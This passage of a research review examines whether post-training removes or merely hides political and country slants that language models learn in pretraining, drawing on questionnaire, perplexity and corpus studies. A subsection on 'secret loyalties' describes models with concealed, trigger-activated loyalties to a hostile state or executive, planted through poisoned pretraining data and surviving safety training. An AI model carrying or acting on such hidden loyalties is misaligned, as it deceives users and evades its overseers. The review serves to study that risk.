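# Whether post-training overrides or merely masks political slant acquired in pretraining

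## Pretraining, post-training and four accounts of where a slant comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When researchers ask them about taxes, migration or foreign governments, the answers often show a political slant, meaning a pattern of stances that favours one political side or one country. A stance is a consistent tendency to support or oppose a particular policy, government or actor. Developers train these models in two broad phases, pretraining and then post-training. Researchers disagree about which phase a slant comes from, and about whether post-training can remove a slant acquired in pretraining.

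### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining is the first and largest phase. Developers gather a very large body of text, mostly web pages but also books, academic papers, encyclopedias and computer code. Over trillions of tokens, they train the network to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters to give that token a higher probability. Developers don't have to label any of the text as true, fair or left-wing.

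The resulting network is a base model. It has learned a great deal about the world and about how people write, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of Italy, a base model may respond with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a longer example. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush's name and then runs on into Jeb Bush, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Likewise, a base model given "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" may produce a newspaper column, a forum quarrel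 or the next item of a questionnaire, and a researcher who wants to know its political stance has to infer it from that text.

Post-training covers all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, including safety training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example conversations with the kind of reply they want and train the model to imitate them. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on these conversations. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 examples written by people, according to Barolo, while newer systems often use millions and include some written by other models. The model learns from these examples that a reply should follow a question and what tone the reply should take.

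Preference optimisation comes next. People, or models standing in for them, compare several replies to the same prompt and mark which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how the annotators would score a reply. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert stresses that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given reply, whereas preference optimisation judges whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid. This makes it easy for political preferences to enter the model, because an annotator who keeps choosing the more progressive of two answers passes on that preference without having to write it down.

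The result is a chat model, which papers also call an instruct or aligned model. Real pipelines have more steps than this outline. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer documents, followed by SFT, preference tuning and further reinforcement learning. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on cleaner text. It counts as pretraining for the question of where a slant comes from, because it happens before the base model is complete.

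### Four accounts and what they predict

Suppose a chat model leans left on a political questionnaire. The slant may be *installed*, meaning the base model lacked it and post-training created it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues this about bias towards particular countries. Or the slant may be *amplified*, meaning the base model already had it in weak or mixed form and post-training strengthened it or selected it from among other tendencies. Barolo describes the effect of RLHF on political answers this way, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that post-training "elicits rather than installs" character traits.

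Lambert holds a similar view of abilities, comparing a base model to a racing car's chassis, from which a good team gets more speed over a season. But Lambert says this view suits light post-training better than the compute-heavy kind that leading developers now use. The same caution ought to apply to politics, because the more post-training a developer does, the less safe it is to assume that all of a chat model's slant was already in the base model.

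The other two accounts start from a base model that has a clear slant and a chat model that does not show it, or shows a different one. The slant is *masked* if post-training hides it in ordinary use but leaves it in the model. It is *overridden* if post-training removes it, so that it does not return under other conditions, such as questions in another language, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to act against its post-training) or further fine-tuning (any additional training of the finished chat model).

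| Account | Base model | Chat model in ordinary use | Other languages | Jailbreaks | Further fine-tuning on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | No slant | Slant | Weaker where post-training had few examples | Slant fades | Slant may fade as post-training wears off |
| Amplified | Weak slant, or opposed stances that average out | Clear slant | Varies with the mix of views in each language's text | Weak or mixed pattern reappears | Answers drift back towards the mixed pattern |
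| Masked | Clear slant | Neutral, or a different slant | Original slant shows where post-training was thin | Original slant returns | Original slant returns, often quickly |
| Overridden | Clear slant | Neutral, or a different slant | Original slant stays away | Stays away | Stays away unless the new text teaches it afresh |

These are tendencies, not strict deductions. A chat model may answer differently in Chinese because English post-training didn't affect its Chinese answers, because its Chinese pretraining text leaned another way, or because Chinese annotators rewarded other replies. Only the base model's answers in Chinese can help distinguish these explanations. The base model's score and the chat model's score in ordinary use would be the same whether post-training masked the slant or overrode it, so comparing the two scores can't show which happened. Overriding is also harder to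 establish than masking, because a single condition under which the old slant comes back refutes it, while repeated failures to bring the slant back only make it more likely.

Asking whether post-training overrides or masks a slant assumes that the base model has one, which is disputed. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, found no left-of-centre lean in base models but called the result inconclusive. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found political stances in most of the base models they tested. If a base model has no slant, post-training has nothing to override or mask, and only the installed account remains. The answer may also differ by topic, so one model could have an installed stance on immigration and a masked one on Taiwan.

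### A mixture of speakers

A simple piece of arithmetic shows why these accounts are so easy to confuse. Pretraining text comes from millions of people, and it seldom states outright what its writer believes. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore describe a base model as a mixture. Its prediction is an average over the speakers who might be talking, each weighted by how likely the context makes that speaker. For the answer to a political question this gives

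p(answer) = Σₛ p(s) × p(answer | s)

where p(s) is the weight of speaker s, p(answer | s) is how often that speaker gives the answer, and Σₛ means adding up over all speakers.

Suppose half of the speakers that a base model imitates lean left and give the left-wing answer to some question 90% of the time, while the other half lean right and give it 10% of the time. The base model then gives the left-wing answer with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, which a questionnaire would record as neutral. If post-training raises the weight of the left-leaning speakers to 85% and does nothing else, the probability becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The model now clearly leans left, although no speaker's views have changed. In the terms used above, the slant is amplified, because post-training selected one of two strong tendencies that the base model already had, though the two scores alone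 would suggest that it was installed.

Post-training could also have reached 78% by leaving the weights equal and changing what the speakers say, so that the left-leaning half gives the left-wing answer 98% of the time and the right-leaning half 58%. Post-training would then have created a new kind of speaker, a right-leaning one who mostly gives the left-wing answer, and the slant would be much closer to an installed one. The two chat models score the same on the questionnaire. But if a jailbreak or a change of language makes the weights equal again, the model with altered weights falls to 50%, while the model with altered speakers stays at 78%.

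Several theoretical descriptions of post-training support the version in which the weights on possible speakers shift. Kang and colleagues argue that the likely speaker in a base model depends heavily on the context, while instruction tuning fixes one consistent voice that varies little with context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. In this account, training shifts weight towards characters who would have given that reply, and the text of a later conversation can shift the weights again.

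For preference optimisation there is an exact result. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible outcome of such training looks like:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the reward for the reply, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. To get from 50% to 78% in the example, the factor for the left-wing answer must be about 3.5 times the factor for the right-wing one, which requires a reward advantage of roughly 1.27 times β. With a stronger penalty, the same annotator preference moves the answers less. The factor is above zero for any finite reward, so the ideal outcome makes some replies rarer but removes none. Actual training only approximates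 this ideal.

The mixture is also a simplification in another way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than selecting one whole speaker. Such an assistant might take its economic views from one group and its manners from another, so a single weight for "left-leaning speakers" would describe it only roughly.

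Post-training can mask or override a slant only if the base model already has one, so suppose that left-leaning speakers have 85% of the weight after pretraining. The base model gives the left-wing answer 78% of the time, and its developer wants balance. Post-training that masks the slant changes the weights to 50:50 in ordinary conversations, so the chat model gives the left-wing answer 50% of the time, but each group of speakers still answers as before. If a question in another language restores the old weights, the rate returns to 78%. Post-training that overrides the slant might instead change the speakers, so that both groups give the left-wing answer half the time. The rate is then 50% under any weights, so no change of context can bring the slant back.

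Overriding as thorough as that would leave the model unable to write a convincing speech for either side. A more realistic form leaves the speakers alone and keeps their weights equal unless the prompt calls for a side. Masking and overriding then differ partly in how far the balance extends beyond ordinary use. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which also treats a model as a weighted sum of components, proves under certain assumptions that some prompt can always bring out a behaviour that training has weakened but not removed.

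The return of a slant is therefore evidence of masking only when the new condition does not itself favour that side. A request for an essay in the voice of a socialist makes the model put nearly all its weight on left-leaning speakers, so any model that can imitate a socialist, even a model with no slant, will write a left-wing essay. Masking requires only that a change of context can shift the weight the model gives to different speakers. It does not require a hidden agent like the "masked shoggoth" that Marks and colleagues discuss, a model with aims of its own that plays the assistant to further them.

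### The bearing on secret loyalties

A slant can arise without anyone intending it, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* specifies that someone must have caused a secret loyalty on purpose. The term means a model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of possible principals. The research agenda notes that a model may act on its loyalty only when a narrow trigger appears, or may look for opportunities in every conversation. Someone who could slip text into pretraining data might try to plant such a loyalty before safety training begins. If post-training overrides what a model acquired in pretraining, routine safety training would offer some protection even against a loyalty the developer didn't know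 about. If post-training only masks what the model acquired, the loyalty could survive into the released model and go undetected in ordinary tests.

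## Political content in pretraining data and its trace in base models

A base model acquires its political stances from its pretraining text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about that text, so researchers looking for the origin of a slant work with the few models whose corpora are public. Ceron and colleagues examined OLMo, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three such model families chosen to minimize overlap in their training text. The first version of their paper covered OLMo 2, and a 2026 revision replaced it with OLMo 3.

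OLMo has two pretraining corpora. Dolma is mostly scraped web pages, and Dolmino is a smaller, more heavily filtered collection used for midtraining. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, a web corpus, and Pythia on the Pile, a mixed collection. OLMo is the only one of the three for which Ceron and colleagues could also examine the SFT and DPO data and the model after each stage.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

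Classifying every document in these corpora would take too much computing power, so Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and the Pile. They left out collections of code and non-English text. To check whether sample size mattered, they drew samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from OLMo 2's Dolma, and the share of left-leaning documents was nearly the same in both (4.1% and 4.3%).

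In the revised study, two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. The instructions tied these labels to US party politics, with "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning wording and "death tax" as an example of right-leaning wording. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the study used the other model's label. If one labelled it left and the other right, the study used Gemma's label.

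On 2,923 human-labelled US news articles, each model alone labelled about 70% correctly. Most of the errors were slanted articles labelled neutral. Qwen correctly labelled 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma 50% and 68%. Errors of this kind would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is. Errors on neutral text, which makes up about 95% of the documents in the pretraining samples, could make it look more left-leaning. If the models wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up roughly a quarter of all documents labelled left.

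Subject to that caution, the revised study found that the post-training data contained proportionally less politically slanted material than the pretraining data, but that this material leaned more heavily left. Slanted documents made up 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.46% of the post-training data. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining corpora, 6.28 in the SFT data and 4.46 in the DPO data.

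Ceron and colleagues also checked the documents' sources against a list of 94 much-visited US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 79.9% (Dolmino 3) and 85.9% (RefinedWeb) of the documents from these outlets. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left. The first version of the paper corrected for that imbalance and still attributed 59% to 65% of these documents to left-leaning outlets.

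Left-leaning and right-leaning text also came from different kinds of sources. In OLMo 2's corpora, The Guardian and HuffPost were the largest sources of left-leaning text, while right-leaning text came more often from blogs. After the stricter filtering for Dolmino, the right-leaning text consisted almost entirely of blog posts, with the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia among the prominent sites. A base model might therefore learn to associate left-wing positions with edited, informative prose. If so, post-training that only taught the model to write in that register could shift its politics to the left, even with no political examples. Ceron and colleagues did not test this, and counting the political documents in the post-training data could not reveal this kind of amplification.

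### Comparing the documents with the models

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negated and an inverted one, and with 12 different instructions. The researchers sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The score for a statement is

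r = (A − D) / (A + D)

where A is the number of answers that agree and D the number that disagree. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model answers consistently, and a score near 0 means that it wavers.

They then combined the statements into eight policy issues, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration policy:

stance on a policy = Σⱼ |rⱼ| × aⱼ × rⱼ / Σⱼ |rⱼ|

Here rⱼ is the score for statement j, and aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with that statement favours the policy and −1 if it goes against it. The factor |rⱼ| gives consistent answers more weight. For example, if a policy has two statements, both in its favour, and a model scores 0.8 on one and −0.2 on the other, the plain average is 0.30 but the weighted stance is 0.60. A base model answers most statements inconsistently, so its result depends heavily on the few that it happens to answer consistently.

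A corpus's score on a policy is the number of documents that support it minus the number that oppose it, divided by their sum. A language model labels each document as supporting or opposing the policy. In a test on 200 documents, Qwen3.6-27B had an average precision of 0.77, meaning that about three-quarters of its labels were correct. Precision was lowest for law and order, at 0.69. The table gives the counts for OLMo 2 and the scores calculated from them.

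| Policy issue | Dolma: support / oppose | Score | SFT data: support / oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 / 438 | 0.53 | 181 / 15 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 / 534 | 0.23 | 72 / 12 | 0.71 |
| Environmental protection | 1,513 / 376 | 0.60 | 304 / 9 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society | 4,219 / 1,137 | 0.58 | 1,466 / 43 | 0.94 |
| Law and order | 1,310 / 1,774 | −0.15 | 51 / 115 | −0.39 |
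| Liberal economic policy | 681 / 2,134 | −0.52 | 44 / 108 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 363 / 1,289 | −0.56 | 17 / 56 | −0.53 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 / 588 | −0.17 | 17 / 87 | −0.67 |

The stances of OLMo 3's base model correlate with those of its two pretraining corpora at 0.92 and 0.91. Pythia's correlation with the Pile is 0.66, which is not statistically significant. The base models mostly agree with each other, favouring more welfare spending and environmental protection and leaning away from free-market economics. Pythia is an exception on migration, where it slightly favours restriction.

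After SFT and DPO, the OLMo models keep these directions and hold them more consistently. For OLMo 2, the correlation with the training data is already 0.88 between Dolma and the base model, which leaves little room to rise, and it reaches 0.93 between the DPO data and the DPO model. Because the stances already appear in most base models, Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining probably sets their direction. They add that other researchers have had only limited success in changing a model's politics through post-training, but concede that they cannot tell whether post-training strengthens the stances or mainly teaches the model to answer consistently.

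### What the correlations leave open

With only eight policy issues as data points, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.99 by the standard formula, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to near-perfect. The same issue label can also cover different subjects. In the OLMo 2 analysis, the questionnaire's foreign policy statements were mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents dealt with the Middle East, Russia and Ukraine, Guantánamo and US trade.

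Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the scores. A base model that scores 0.1 on four issues and −0.1 on the other four has the same correlation with its data as a chat model that scores 0.8 and −0.8 on those issues. Post-training could therefore make a slant eight times as strong without changing the correlation. If the base models' weak scores are real, post-training amplified a slant, but if they are noise that happened to fall in the right direction, post-training may have introduced most of it.

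A larger problem is that the pretraining corpora are so similar. Their stance scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. When two corpora correlate at 0.96, a model that correlates at 0.92 with one must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other, even if it was never trained on it. The SFT data is similar too. Its scores in the table above have the same sign as Dolma's on all eight issues and correlate with them at about 0.93. A base model with no political stances, post-trained on that SFT data, could therefore appear to have acquired its stances from Dolma.

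The evidence against the installed account therefore comes mainly from the base models' own answers, and the correlations add little. The OLMo 3 data also provide some direct evidence for amplification. The SFT data take a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data do so on three. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division outside politics, in OLMo 3 7B's fixed answers to arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. Between pretraining and the end of post-training, fixed answers that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of prompts, while those that did not rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

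The OLMo result does not distinguish masking from overriding. OLMo's post-training data leans the same way as its pretraining data, so post-training had no opposing slant to hide or remove. It is also unsafe to extend the result from domestic policy to preferences between countries, where *It's the humans, not the data* points to post-training as the source.

### Supreme Court cases and a second web corpus

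Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) earlier made a similar comparison with narrower questions in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They asked eight models 30 times for their view of each of 32 US Supreme Court cases, on matters such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, for which a survey had already recorded public opinion. They then searched five public corpora for documents on the same cases and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human annotators.

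Two post-trained OLMo models correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, well below the 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. The OLMo 3 result uses averages over broad policy areas, which smooth out disagreements on single topics, while the lower results compare 32 separate cases. The squared correlations imply that the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases in the more strongly correlated of the two post-trained models, and about 85% of the variation between issues in OLMo 3's base model.

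Xu and colleagues found that most models matched the corpora better than they matched survey respondents. But six of the eight models correlated significantly with each of Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whether or not they had been trained on them. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly higher than the correlation with Democratic respondents (0.48). A match with a corpus may therefore reflect views common across the English-language web more than the influence of that corpus.

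All eight models had been post-trained, so the study alone cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence because the SFT data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10.

Findings differ on how far the lean in web text extends to economics. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analysed 15 topics in C4, a web corpus behind several Google models, and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, abortion and gay rights but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In OLMo 2's Dolma, by contrast, documents against liberal economic policy outnumber those in favour by three to one. The corpora, topics and labelling methods all differ, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Still, the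 results suggest that a single left-to-right ratio is a poor guide to what a model would learn about taxation.

### Experiments that change the text

Changing the training text while holding everything else fixed can avoid the problem of corpora that all look alike. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this with two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It used continued pretraining, which applies the original kind of training to an existing model with a chosen body of text. The six bodies of text were news and Reddit posts, each divided into left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources.

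They then gave the models the political compass test, a set of 62 statements that yields an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.61.

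Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extremely partisan model by adding more text and training for longer. RoBERTa stayed close to the centre on economics and never approached the ends of the social scale. They suggest that leanings from the original pretraining are hard to alter. Their experiments are the clearest early evidence that pretraining text can cause political stances. But neither model was an assistant, and the partisan text came last and in a block, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes political text with everything else. They also did no post-training afterwards, so the experiments cannot show whether the shifts would have survived it.

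*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports a larger shift in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, after adapting it to political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The experiment measured how often the model adopted the user's position in debates with simulated users of different politics. The unadapted model and the Wikipedia version yielded more readily to users on the left, while the Grokipedia version yielded most to users on the right, especially the radical right. Yielding in a debate is different from holding a stance, so this reversal does not contradict the small shifts that Feng and colleagues measured. It does show that a moderate amount of further text could change which users the model yielded to. These experiments used ordinary partisan sources; Chinese state media and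 deliberately planted text raise further questions about who shapes the data.

### A comparison that needs no answers

All the evidence from base models so far depends on getting them to answer questions, which they do badly. Labat and colleagues found in 2026 that base models' answers to surveys varied so much with the wording that no bias could be assessed from them. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid the difficulty by measuring how well a model predicts text that politicians have already written. Their measure is perplexity:

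perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(text))

where L is the number of tokens and P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A lower value means that the text surprises the model less.

Lerner and Yvon compared five base models with their chat versions on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches, after matching the parties' texts for length. For the manifestos, they ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, using a measure related to perplexity that counts characters instead of tokens. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 would mean equal treatment, social democratic parties scored 3.0 to 3.3 in the base models, and nationalist and radical right parties scored 0.4 to 0.7. The scores in the chat versions were almost the same. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of base and chat models correlated at 0.99 across parties. They infer that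 the unequal treatment comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

The ranking looks more like familiarity with mainstream parties than a simple preference for the left, since the base models predicted conservative manifestos better than those of socialist and other left parties. Predicting a text well is also different from endorsing it. In terms of the mixture of speakers, perplexity reflects how well a model can imitate a party's politicians and how much probability it gives them, whereas a questionnaire records which speaker the model imitates when a user asks for an opinion. Post-training could reverse a chat model's reply on migration while barely changing its predictions of parliamentary speeches. The near-identical perplexities are therefore consistent with either a masked or an amplified slant, but they count against the idea that post-training rewrites everything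 a model has learned about politics.

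## Base and chat models compared on political tests

A base model and its chat version rank political parties' texts by predictability in almost the same order, but they answer political questions differently. Most base models score near the centre, while most chat models lean to one side. The evidence that post-training causes political slant comes largely from four comparisons of such answers. Three measured left-right slant, and the fourth measured preferences between countries.

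### Left and right on questionnaires

Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests, most of them popular online quizzes, to 24 conversational models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model took each test ten times. Rozado put a randomly chosen introduction and closing phrase around every question so that no single wording could decide the result. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to one of the test's permitted answers.

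On the political compass test, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social issues, which is left of centre on both. Most of the other tests also placed the models left of centre. The main exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrists, and Rozado had no explanation for this.

The five base models came from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre on all the tests, but their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated test-taker that answered at random. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, against 11% for the conversational models. When Rozado read a sample of the replies, his interpretation matched GPT-3.5's in 93% of cases for the conversational models but only 56% for the base models. Rozado therefore calls the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

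Rozado's paper also suggests that pretraining text may have given the models a left-leaning tendency that becomes visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning itself is politically neutral. Alternatively, many developers may have copied ChatGPT's preferences by training their models on its output, though Rozado doubts that this could explain the slant of every model in the sample.

A further experiment showed how easily post-training can shift a model's political slant. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 left-leaning passages, some from magazines and books and some written by GPT-3.5 itself, and the resulting model scored on the left in political tests. A version fine-tuned on about 32,000 right-leaning passages (6.8 million tokens) scored on the right. Since ChatGPT's models already leaned left, later training had reversed an earlier slant in the right-leaning version.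 Rozado did not test whether it had masked that slant or overridden it.

A third version, trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides, scored near the centre, as the base models had. Rozado judged that the base models scored there because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out, whereas this version gave moderate answers throughout.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, improved on this design in several ways. They tested four base models (Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) alongside the chat version of each. Because the political compass test has little documentation and contains loaded statements, they added statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, for a total of 89. They presented each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning.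 They asked about each version in ten ways, nine of which let the model reply in its own words.

A second model classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements belonging to one political side, Faulborn and colleagues calculated

B(side) = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies. The overall score is

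score = (B(right) − B(left)) / 2

and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Then B(left) is 0.5, B(right) is −0.3, and the score is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because its agreement with the left cancels its agreement with the right. This matters for base models, which often repeat one answer whatever the question.

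The base models all scored around zero, and the chat versions in all three families scored further left. The chat models stayed on the left however the researchers phrased the request, but the base models' scores changed with the wording. Llama 2 7B appeared moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond", so its average near zero combines quite different results. The base models' averages are also imprecise, because the researchers discarded the many replies that their classifier could not label with confidence.

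Two of the chat results limit what can be concluded from the comparison. Even the most slanted models scored only about halfway between the centre and the far left. GPT-4, which had certainly been through post-training, scored close to the centre, while the older GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left. Post-training therefore often produces a left-wing slant, but not always.

### The shift measured against American voters

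A score of −0.4 gives little indication of how a model compares with real people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put models on the same scale as voters. They used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and a comparable set from 2024. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of answers that best captures how respondents differ. On the 2022 scale, self-described Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and Strong Republicans about +4.2.

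A 2026 revision of the paper compares the base and chat versions of three models. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers used its most frequent answer to each question.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
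| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

The largest of these shifts is almost half the distance between Strong Democrats and Strong Republicans. On the 2022 questions, the three chat models all scored around −2.75, just short of the Strong Democrats' score. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, compared with −2.53 for Strong Democrats.

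Most of the base models were within about a point of voters who identified with neither party. The exception was Llama on the 2022 questions. Its base model scored −1.73, between the averages for Weak and Strong Democrats, so nearly two-thirds of the chat version's lean was present before post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the partisan pattern. Llama's result on the 2022 questions fits amplification better, while the results for Qwen and Falcon fit either explanation.

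The study's standard prompt tells the model to pretend to be a US voter. A base model that followed such a prompt by imitating a cross-section of the electorate would also score near the centre. Its score would reflect the mixture of speakers it had learned to imitate, and post-training would have replaced that mixture with one type of voter.

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training makes the answers more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance, which for answers of this kind is

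variance = 1 − m²

where m is the average answer. An even split gives a variance of 1, and a model that always takes the same side has a variance of 0. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, whose variance was about 0.79. The chat models fell to the level of strong partisans, at about 0.61. In terms of individual answers, that is a change from roughly 73% on one side to 81%.

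The researchers take this as evidence that post-training makes a model's positions more coherent. But the formula uses only the average, so any model that moves from a mixture of answers to mostly liberal ones scores as more consistent. The greater consistency is therefore largely another measure of the leftward shift. Faulborn and colleagues' finding that chat models keep their position when the wording changes is better evidence of coherence.

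### Preferences between countries

In *It's the humans, not the data*, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent tested seven pairs of base and chat models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a different kind of slant. The models come from three Western developers (Mistral in France, and Meta and Google in the United States) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one of them, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, and B calls the intrusion deliberate. They inserted the names of real countries in 28 pairings and asked the model which country had acted more justifiably. For each type of dispute, some versions made the first-named country the aggressor and others made it the defender, so that a tendency to judge against aggressors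 would not look like a preference for a particular country.

They paired this question with its opposite, asking which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and its opponent for the second. A model that chooses China both times is probably reacting to the name or its position in the text. The researchers kept a scenario only if the chosen country changed between the two questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of 14 models and three languages (English, French and Chinese).

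This coherence filter left 31 of the 79 scenarios. Selecting scenarios by the behaviour of the models under test could inflate the results, but changing the threshold made little difference. At 50%, 75 scenarios remained and no effect changed direction. At 90%, 18 remained and the largest score in the study rose only from 2.91 to 3.05.

The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. Zero means both answers are equally likely, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Bladon and Bent averaged the scores from both answer orders to remove any preference for the answer listed first. If a model adds 1.0 to whichever country comes first and also favours China by 0.5, China scores 1.5 when listed first and −0.5 when listed second. The average, 0.5, is the preference for China alone.

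With English prompts, the models from Chinese developers scored as follows on favourability towards China. The shifts come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen shows the effect most clearly. Its base model was not significantly different from neutral, with odds of about 0.86 to 1 for China, equivalent to choosing China about 46% of the time. Its chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1, or about 95% of the time. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat model's final odds.

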